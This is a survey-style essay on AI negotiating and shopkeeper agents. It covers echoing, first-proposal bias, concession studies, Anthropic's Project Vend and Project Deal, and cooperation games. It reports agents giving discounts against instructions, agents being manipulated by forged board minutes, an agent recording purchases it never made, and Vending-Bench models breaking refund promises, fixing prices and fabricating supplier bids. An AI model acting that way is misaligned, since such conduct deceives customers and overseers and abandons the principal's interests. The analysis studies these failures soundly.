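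The two-field form's effect also counts against simple agreeableness, since writing "customer" in a box does not tell an agent to refuse anything. The team had the data to test whether echoing was linked to the prices customers got, by comparing their final scores in conversations with and without echoing, but it reports only that outcomes varied a lot within the same set-up.

Assistant training alone can't be enough to cause echoing, since every model in the study had it and some rarely echoed. A particular developer's version of that training might still be enough.

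*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) tested the message labels directly. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages marked "user" or "assistant" and is trained to write the next assistant message. When two models talk to each other, each should receive its own lines marked "assistant" and its partner's marked "user". If both receive the same transcript with the same labels, one of them receives its partner's words marked as its own.

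Luo and Laban had one agent play a client with a problem and another play the person responding. In the baseline condition, the agents worked from a shared transcript with fixed labels. In the second condition, the software tracked who had said what and relabelled the history before each reply, so that each agent saw its own lines labelled "self" and the other agent's labelled "partner". The words and their order stayed the same.

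With the fixed labels, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which of nine model pairs was talking. In one conversation, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asked for help and then, on its next turn, asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" After relabelling, the reviewers found no echoing in any pair.

The zero seems a little too low, because a judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations and the two annotators rejected every flag. By the judge's count, echoing between two GPT-4o-mini agents fell from 76% to 7.2%, which is a very large drop by either count. Between two DeepSeek agents it fell only from 32% to 22%, and in one pairing it rose from 4% to 7%. Relabelling also reduced, but did not stop, the clients' gradual drift away from their personas.

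So wrong labels can produce echoing without any change to the model, but they may not have caused it at Salesforce. The code for the failed reminders looks for the agent's last message under "assistant" and adds the agent's own identity there, which implies that each agent already saw its own lines correctly labelled. If so, most of the relabelling fix was already in place, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in two thirds of its conversations. The clients in *SPASM* also had no budget or score to protect, so that experiment can't show whether clearer labels would save a customer money.

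Even with correct labels, the hotel's messages reach the customer agent under "user", and in training, the text under that label came from someone the model was supposed to help. An agent could therefore know which lines were its own and still treat the hotel as its client. This explanation involves both labelling and training, but supervised fine-tuning could teach the habit without preference training. Luo and Laban make the related point that relabelling may only treat a symptom if the root cause is training.

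Later work suggests that the assistant role and a cooperative manner are linked inside the model. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a small Qwen model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on the assistant's side from its average on the user's side to get a direction pointing from assistant to user. They then compared this direction with those for 20 traits typical of assistants. "Accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" pointed most strongly towards the assistant, though the correlations were modest, and "deferential" leaned slightly towards the user.

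When Jeong and colleagues pushed the model's activity in the user direction, its messages became shorter and more casual. It also predicted more often that a user would give up on a conversation, in 67% of cases instead of 48%, although it rarely picked the right moment. In multi-turn simulations, the user signal weakened as the conversation went on, much as the customer agents at Salesforce tended to slip late. Jeong and colleagues did not examine the model before its assistant training, so the link to training rests on earlier work that they cite. But if speaking as the assistant and being too accommodating occur together, the causation could run opposite to the shoe story, with a customer agent first slipping into the assistant's role and becoming more accommodating as a result.

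## Simulated markets: taking the first offer and conceding early

Each customer agent in the echoing study dealt with a single seller. In a market with many sellers, an agent can also cost its customer money by settling too soon, even if no one persuades it to. Microsoft researchers built such a market for *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Its larger version had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents.

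### Ordering a meal

The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or, in a second version, contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. Alice Babel, for instance, wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

Alice's agent first searches for restaurants and gets a list of names and descriptions, ten to a page. It then messages some of them to ask about prices and amenities. A restaurant's agent can reply with an ordinary message or with an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. Alice's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. Restaurants can't search for customers, and they don't know anyone's budget.

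Bansal and colleagues score each purchase in dollars:

$$\text{utility} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}$$

Each purchase's score is its fit times its value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a complete order for $10 scores $22 − $10 = $12 for Alice. The same order from a restaurant without live music, which she required, has a fit of 0 and scores −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all completed purchases. The agents had instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price, so they needed to compare offers.

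When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, several models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse with longer lists of ordinary search results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they could see, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more than a hundred and still did worse than with a short list. Some of the loss must therefore come from contacting the wrong businesses or mishandling the replies, rather than from giving up the search early.

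### The first proposal usually won

The researchers also tested whether it mattered which of three proposals arrived first. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post on the same experiments, gives these rates of acceptance:

| Customer's model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
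| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

First-proposal bias is the tendency to accept the first offer received. The mildest case was GPT-4.1, which accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. Qwen3-14B showed no bias, but only because it rarely completed a payment. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food or lowering their prices.

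The ratios are rough. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made about 15 purchases. Claude's ratio of 14 to 1 depends on a single order from the third restaurant.

It's also unclear how much money agents lost by taking the first proposal. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses near the top of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If the three proposals here were equally good too, taking the first was sensible. A test of speed against quality would make the later proposals cheaper and measure how large a discount it takes for agents to choose one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always took the first proposal, yet Microsoft lists it among the models that came close to the best possible welfare when they started with three good matches. It also beat a simulated buyer that picks at random among businesses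 meeting every requirement. An agent that paid the first suitable business to answer, without comparing prices, would probably do no better than that buyer, so Claude may have compared prices in the chat before the formal proposals arrived.

In the companion test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly among the three positions in the search results, which rules out a general preference for whatever comes first. The models seem to favor the first proposal because it arrives when they have nothing to compare it with. Bansal and colleagues call this satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. They add that it may be more than "a training artifact", because commercial and open models share it. But the open models had also been through assistant training, so the similarity isn't evidence against training as the cause.

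The problem persists. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, counts a model's choices as preferences only if the model passes a check for the first-proposal effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards earlier options in shopping agents.

### Haggling over a house

With only one seller, the price depends on how much each side concedes. The seller has a lowest acceptable price, and the buyer has a highest. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. Negotiation researchers call this range of prices the zone of possible agreement.

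*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies a negotiation over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller will not go below $225,000 and the buyer cannot go above $235,000, but neither knows the other's limit. Any price between those limits divides $10,000 between them. At $228,000, for example, the buyer gains $7,000 and the seller $3,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house typically settled at $230,000, an even split. Shah and colleagues had each of four smaller OpenAI models negotiate with itself 100 times.

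| Negotiators | Typical price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

The rigidity scores come from an S-shaped curve fitted to each side's offers:

$$y(x) = d + b\tanh(ax - c)$$

Here $x$ is the round and $y$ the offer. The size of $b$ determines how far the offers move in total, and the size of $a$ how suddenly they move. The steep part of the curve lasts about $1.32/|a|$ rounds. The concession-rigidity index (CRI) compares this with $T$, the length of the whole negotiation:

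$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

A score near 1 means that a party made nearly all its concessions in a short burst, and a score near 0 means that it conceded steadily throughout the negotiation. Human buyers scored 0.64 in negotiations of 5.6 rounds, so they made most of their concessions within about two rounds.

By this measure, all the models were softer buyers than people. GPT-4.1-mini was the softest, which Shah and colleagues read as a sign of over-compliance, while GPT-4o-mini was a slightly firmer seller than people. But these results don't match the sale prices. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and GPT-4o-mini's sellers sold the house for their minimum.

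The index, however, ignores how much a party concedes. If a buyer offers $225,000 and never moves, the offers form a flat line. A curve with a very small $a$ fits that line well, which pushes the score towards 0, as if the buyer had been conceding throughout. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers typically opened at $225,000 and closed there, so their score may come from not changing their offer.

Shah and colleagues also treat the opening offer of $225,000 as a failure to assert value. But the buyer prompts in their appendix, which come from later variants of the experiment, set that same figure as the target price. If the main prompts did too, the buyers were following instructions and opening with a tough offer.

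Several sellers revealed their lowest price early, against instructions, and with two of the four models, sellers typically left the whole $10,000 to the buyer. Compared with people, that is over-cooperation in the strict sense. It is harder to attribute to a generally agreeable model, because the same model also played the buyer, and two equally agreeable parties should settle near the middle. The outcome also didn't always favour the buyer. In variants that changed each side's bargaining power and included details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4.1-nano usually settled at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller.

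### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities can give way on points that matter little to itself and ask for something valuable in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), from the same Salesforce group as the echoing study, tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated car sale. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each had private weights for how much each term mattered, and some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A large Qwen3 model played both roles, and the team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

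Halfway through the negotiation, informed buyers identified the other side's priorities in their reasoning text with more than 70% accuracy, so the agents had taken in the list. But having it didn't help them much. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, sellers averaged 0.446 when neither side had a list and 0.402 when only the seller had one. The buyers' average rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers' drop is small enough that it could be chance, but a well-informed seller should have gained.

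Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead. Buyers, played by the same Qwen model, tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. As with echoing, this difference between the roles counts against a general tendency to please, and the sellers behaved more like salespeople looking after a customer.

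Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. This didn't make the contracts more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20% among informed agents. In one example, each side's plan made sense on its own but interfered with the other's. So the agents could state a trade but had trouble carrying it through several rounds.

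The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Other studies also found this effect, called anchoring. In a simulated camera sale in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the final price was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520, and lower still when the buyer opened. In a market described in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the other side's opening offers also moved toward the first offer, although no rule required this. An opening price can reasonably influence an agent because it can be a clue to the seller's limit, but it shouldn't outweigh the agent's own priorities when the agent knows them.

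### Slower than theory, and sometimes at a loss

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that agents reached agreement more slowly than economic theory predicts, the opposite of what one might expect if they agreed too readily. They ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment.

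With this game's discount factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round is worth only 81% (0.9²) of the same profit agreed in the first. In theory, the opening party can work out what the other would accept and should offer it almost immediately, so agreement should take 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took 2.98 rounds and reached a deal 98.9% of the time. The strongest models haggled longest and captured the most profit before discounting. So neither a fast deal nor a high rate of agreement is good evidence of over-cooperation.

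Loss-making contracts are better evidence, because the prompts told agents to reject them. The weakest model from each company accepted terms that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations on average, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. The only two models in the study that do not reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accepted such terms in 36.2% and 20.0% of negotiations. In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer had promised to pay more than it could expect to earn. Most of these losses look like arithmetic errors, because a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand to check whether a contract is profitable, whereas a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

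### Telling eagerness from the alternatives

An agent can get a poor deal because it is eager to agree, stops at the first adequate option, anchors on the opening price or has a weak strategy. The result looks the same to the customer, but each cause suggests a different fix.

| Cause of the poor deal | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Eagerness to agree | The other side makes the same offers in neutral language |
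| Stopping at the first adequate option | All offers arrive together |
| Anchoring | The agent names the first price |
| Weak strategy | Someone else does the calculation or plans the concessions |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, came closest to isolating eagerness. They replaced the opponent with a program that set prices by fixed rules, and used a language model only to put its decisions into words. Some versions of the opponent showed their attitude in their messages, while others used the same pricing rules but revealed little. All 13 agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did worse when the opponent's attitude showed, losing between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of the available gain, even though the attitude was accurate information that should have helped them. The researchers attribute this partly to agents conceding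 too much to warm opponents and partly to agents handling pressure badly, so eagerness explains only some of the loss.

The same agents were good at refusing. In the third of episodes where no price suited both sides, 12 of the 13 agents never made a deal, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one 0.17% of the time. An agent biased towards agreement itself would have made deals more often in these episodes. When a deal was possible, all but GPT-4o-mini reached one at least 95% of the time, but they kept only 52% to 69% of the gain on average. Friendly wording accounts for at most 6.3 points, so it can't explain most of what they missed, though the comparison would not detect an agent that is too accommodating even towards a neutral opponent.

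GPT-4o-mini is a useful case because it appears in several of these studies. It accepted more than a third of Liang and Xu's contracts at a loss to one side, yet here it closed only 52% of the deals that would have benefited both. It barely improved when Zhang and colleagues told it the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. A model that fails in all these ways has a weak strategy, whether or not it is also too agreeable.

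Stopping early can also look like agreeableness. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent received opening bids of $9.00 to $10.50 from three buyers. It pursued only the highest bidder, who could have paid up to $25.40, and never tested another buyer whose budget was $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent asked all three for the list price of $34.99 before choosing. The study describes an "agreeableness" bias toward closing a deal over getting a good one. But the original agent's main mistake was treating a slightly higher opening bid as a sign of who would pay most, and an agent could make that mistake without being agreeable.

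### Preference training as a suspect

None of these studies tested whether preference training was the cause. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, raise the possibility most directly. They had two of Meta's Llama models each negotiate against a copy of itself over two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each agent took all of the good it preferred, they would earn 400 points between them. If they split both goods evenly, they would earn 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, the agents' deals averaged 75–76% of the maximum.

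Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that RLHF may have made the models sycophantic, and so inclined to concede early or settle for whatever sounds fair. They acknowledge in their limitations section that their experiments do not test this. An even split is also an odd example of giving in, because neither agent gains at the other's expense. Each gets 150 points, when a better trade would have given each 200.

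Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, attribute over-accommodation to instruction tuning and RLHF, which are designed for cooperative conversation. They took a small model that had already had preference training and used reinforcement learning to train it directly on negotiation. Before this extra training, only 3% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, and afterwards 78% were. The improvement is impressive, but it doesn't show that preference training caused the problem, because a model without preference training might have made equally weak opening offers.

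Training on negotiation can add to the problem. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), two models became more selective about deals after learning to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning then made them too eager to close deals, which the study treats as a reward-design problem. An agent can apparently become over-eager without anyone having rated its answers for pleasantness.

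Liang and Xu argue that RLHF can't be a universal explanation. When models bargained with themselves, the buyer's average share of the profit was 70% for Alibaba's models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. If RLHF had the same effect on every model, it should have moved these shares in the same direction. The results do count against a uniform effect, but each company uses its own ratings and training methods, which could affect bargaining differently. Liang and Xu write that to isolate the cause, researchers would have to vary the later training while keeping the model's underlying ability fixed.

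## Two field trials at Anthropic: a shop and a classified market

In a simulated market, nobody loses anything when an agent overpays, and the researchers decide what the customers want. Two trials at Anthropic used real goods, real money and people who decided for themselves what to ask for. In *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran a small shop for the company's staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Both trials are useful checks on the simulations, although the shop is a rough one because Anthropic kept changing its set-up.

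### A shopkeeper who handed out discount codes

The shop began in Anthropic's San Francisco office as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

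Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but Anthropic found that it was offering them again within days.

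Some of its failures did not come from agreeing too readily. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. An agent that was too eager to please would have said yes and made $85. Claudius also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

### A manager on the same model

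For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it better tools, and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that the team had prompted Cash very hard to put profit first, because Claudius didn't.

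| After the manager arrived | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for leniency that Cash refused | Over 100 |
| Requests for leniency that Cash approved | About eight times as many |

Cash therefore approved roughly 89% of the requests. The fall in discounts may not have made up for the rise in refunds, because a discount gives up only part of the price and a refund gives up all of it. For example, a shop that cut its $2 discounts from ten to two would save $16, but if its $20 refunds rose from one to three, it would lose another $40. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give the real dollar totals. Some of the refunds may also have been deserved, for instance if an order never arrived. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

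Anthropic attributes the manager's weakness to Cash and Claudius running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. A second check is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the first. If a shopkeeper wrongly grants 30% of requests and a manager independently makes the same mistake 30% of the time, both wrongly grant only 9%. If the same arguments persuade both, the figure stays close to 30%.

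The way the two agents talked probably made this worse. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, said in the interview that Cash would start out strict, then make an exception after Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation, and that the two would eventually hold the same view. Cash heard the customer's case from an agent that already favoured it, and nobody argued for the shop.

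Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment with one manager and two agents running daily operations. Over several months, the company saw no operations agent overrule or sidestep the manager, so disobedience doesn't seem to have been the problem. A manager that refused more often might have been effective.

The two agents also sometimes spent the whole night praising each other. In one exchange celebrating almost 13 hours of work and $527, Cash wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement. Petersson guesses that the models still have the habits of a helpful assistant, and that these take over after hours of conversation, when the models' context (the text a model can process at one time) is full of their own messages instead of facts from outside.

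A similar conversation ended the shop's income in a trial at a newspaper, described in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). A reporter posted forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash demanded that a board member confirm them. But the two agents then talked themselves out of their correct suspicion, Cash accepted the minutes, and everything in the machine became free. The reporter was deceiving the agents rather than haggling with them, though, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that an overfull context might have made Claudius lose track of its goals.

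### Looking up the price first

Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its quotes went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic. The inventory system also showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect the money before ordering.

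A procedure like this has an advantage over a manager because a customer's sad story doesn't change a supplier's price. The procedure also prevents simple mistakes, such as selling the cubes at a loss, so the improvement is not good evidence that eagerness to please was the problem.

Firmer prompts also helped, both with the unwise discounts and with the overnight conversations. Andon Labs also found that reminding its agents of the profit goal kept them on track. In the echoing study, by contrast, reminders backfired and stronger prompts did little for the worst model. This may be because a shopkeeper agent is already in a service role, so a reminder only has to change its priorities, while a customer agent has to avoid slipping into that more familiar role.

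From October 2025 the shops made a profit every week, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It's impossible to tell how much the newer models, the tools, the procedures and the prompts each contributed. Anthropic also says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

### Helpfulness training as a suspicion

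Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon Labs says, "All our agents are very sycophantic." By August 2025 it had run seven vending machines on six models, with more than 500 users. It reports that agents often gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, which is over-cooperation in the strict sense.

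One of Andon Labs' examples shows how hard it is to separate agreeableness from bad judgement. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was selling $50 of store credit for $1. A customer offered $1,000 for a thousand of these credits, and the agent first thought this meant $1,000 of credit. When the customer asked it to do the sum correctly, the agent agreed that $1,000 would buy $50,000 of credit and called this an incredible investment. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs concedes that this also shows a serious lack of general reasoning.

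Neither company tested the training explanation, for example by running the shop on an earlier checkpoint, and "training to be helpful" could mean supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both. Neither compared the agent with a human shopkeeper serving the same customers. Those customers were unusual, because Andon Labs placed its machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, where people tried to trick the agents several times a day. A shop with ordinary customers would probably have given away much less.

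### Shopkeepers in 2026

Later trials suggest that newer models are harder to talk into bad deals. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund said that Claudius was better at avoiding prices that were too low when it ran on the latest Sonnet model, so the shop needed a strict manager less. Cash had moved on to new projects, such as selling a mystery box.

About 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that it refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. It handled the forged letter better than the newspaper's machine handled the forged minutes, but refusing illegal goods is an easy test, since even the first Claudius refused sensitive orders while giving away chips. Vendo's failures were in managing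 its purchases. It lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, which suggests that the dismissal came late because of forgetting rather than kindness. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, which firmer bargaining would not have fixed.

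The change is much larger in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, where the prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund but never paid it, reasoning that every dollar mattered. It also fixed prices with competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next models, up to Mythos Preview, were also deceptive, and that Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier behavior. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

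These models had assistant training too, so that training can't be the whole explanation, as with echoing. Petersson attributes the change to newer reinforcement learning, but he hasn't tested that explanation either. Opus 4.6's message to the customer about the false refund was perfectly agreeable, so a study that counted friendly replies would have wrongly scored it as a concession, even though the shop gave up nothing.

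### Sixty-nine employees and their agents

Project Deal, which took place in December 2025, differed in that agents represented both sides. Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in Slack without consulting anyone again, and afterwards the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

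Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Participants rated the fairness of the deals on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant the deal cheated one side and 7 meant it cheated the other. The ratings were close to 4, the midpoint. These ratings are weak evidence about over-cooperation, because the price can still end up in the middle if a buyer and a seller both give way too easily. Participants also couldn't see what a firmer agent would have got for them.

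Participants did not notice quite large price differences between the models. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents.

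As in the simulated negotiations, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is too agreeable or just has a weak strategy. Haiku might have done worse because it conceded too readily or because it judged value badly. One case points to poor judgment of value. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Of the $30 difference, $20 was already in the asking prices, before anyone had pressed Haiku to concede.

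### Does it help to ask for a tough agent?

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another asked for a friendly approach because he would be trading with colleagues. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what they sold for or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1.

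One reading is that prompting can't make Claude a tough negotiator. Anthropic doubts that its agents were bad at following instructions, and cites one that fully adopted the down-on-his-luck cowboy style an employee requested. But talking like a cowboy is much easier than refusing a reasonable counteroffer, so the example doesn't show that an agent told to hold out did so.

The lack of a significant effect also doesn't rule out a useful one, because the data are too limited. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, with a p-value of 0.778. That implies a standard error of about $2, so the true effect could plausibly range from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. A saving of $3.30 would be larger than the benefit of using Opus as the buyer.

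The adjustment for asking prices is also debatable. A high opening price is itself a way of bargaining hard, and in simulated sales the first price named strongly influenced the final price. The adjustment was right if aggressive people simply owned better things, but if they asked for more because they were aggressive, it removed part of the effect Anthropic was looking for.

The setting may also have mattered. The volunteers were trading spare belongings with people they would see at work the next day, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Anthropic also notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

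The comparison between models is more reliable than the one between instructions. Anthropic assigned Opus and Haiku at random and could compare sales of the same item under both, but participants chose their own instructions, which stayed the same in all four markets. Anthropic could have tested toughness just as well by giving each agent friendly instructions in one market and tough ones in another.

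## Are agents more cooperative than people? Payoff games and simulated customers

Neither of Anthropic's trials compared the agents with people doing the same job. Payoff games make that comparison easier because the rules fix what every choice earns and researchers have records of how people play them, though the games are much simpler than a shop.

### When cooperating is a mistake

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round. A common version gives a player these points each time:

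| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Over many rounds, defecting can cost a player the other's future cooperation. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, and that after each round there is a probability $p$ of another. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting from the start if

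$$\frac{3}{1-p} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which holds when $p$ is at least one half. An agent that keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner may therefore be acting entirely in its own interest.

A cooperation rate means little unless we also know how the partner behaved. Against a player who always defects, cooperating earns 0 in every round and defecting earns 1. An agent that cooperates for 100 rounds ends with 0 points instead of 100, which is clearly over-cooperation. An agent that cooperates once and then copies the other player's last move (a strategy called tit for tat) ends with 99, so it loses only one point by starting out friendly.

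### One round: newer models mostly defect

GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people in Brookins and DeBacker's 2023 experiment, but newer models cooperate less often than people. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among AI agents, reports that every modern model it tested defected throughout when the games had no added mechanism to encourage cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times with each of nine models. Eight defected essentially every time, and the exception was GPT-4o, the oldest. The payoffs and prompts differ from those of 2023, but these differences are unlikely to explain a drop in cooperation from 65% to about zero.

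One extra sentence in the prompt could reverse the result. Kundu and colleagues told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but went back to defecting at higher levels.

The models probably did not cooperate out of kindness. If the other player will do whatever I do, we either both cooperate or both defect, and I earn more if we both cooperate. The reasoning the models wrote was mostly about their own gain and seldom about the welfare of both players. However, three models sometimes cooperated when the prompt listed a similarity score as unavailable, which is harder to justify as self-interest. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) reports that firm instructions in the prompt had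 the opposite effect, reversing a model's cooperative default in a trust game.

### Many rounds: cooperation that pays

In repeated games, several recent models almost always cooperate if the other side does. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The table gives the share of moves in which each cooperated.

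| Model | Neutral, facing neutral | Cooperative, facing aggressive | Aggressive, facing cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 88.3% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

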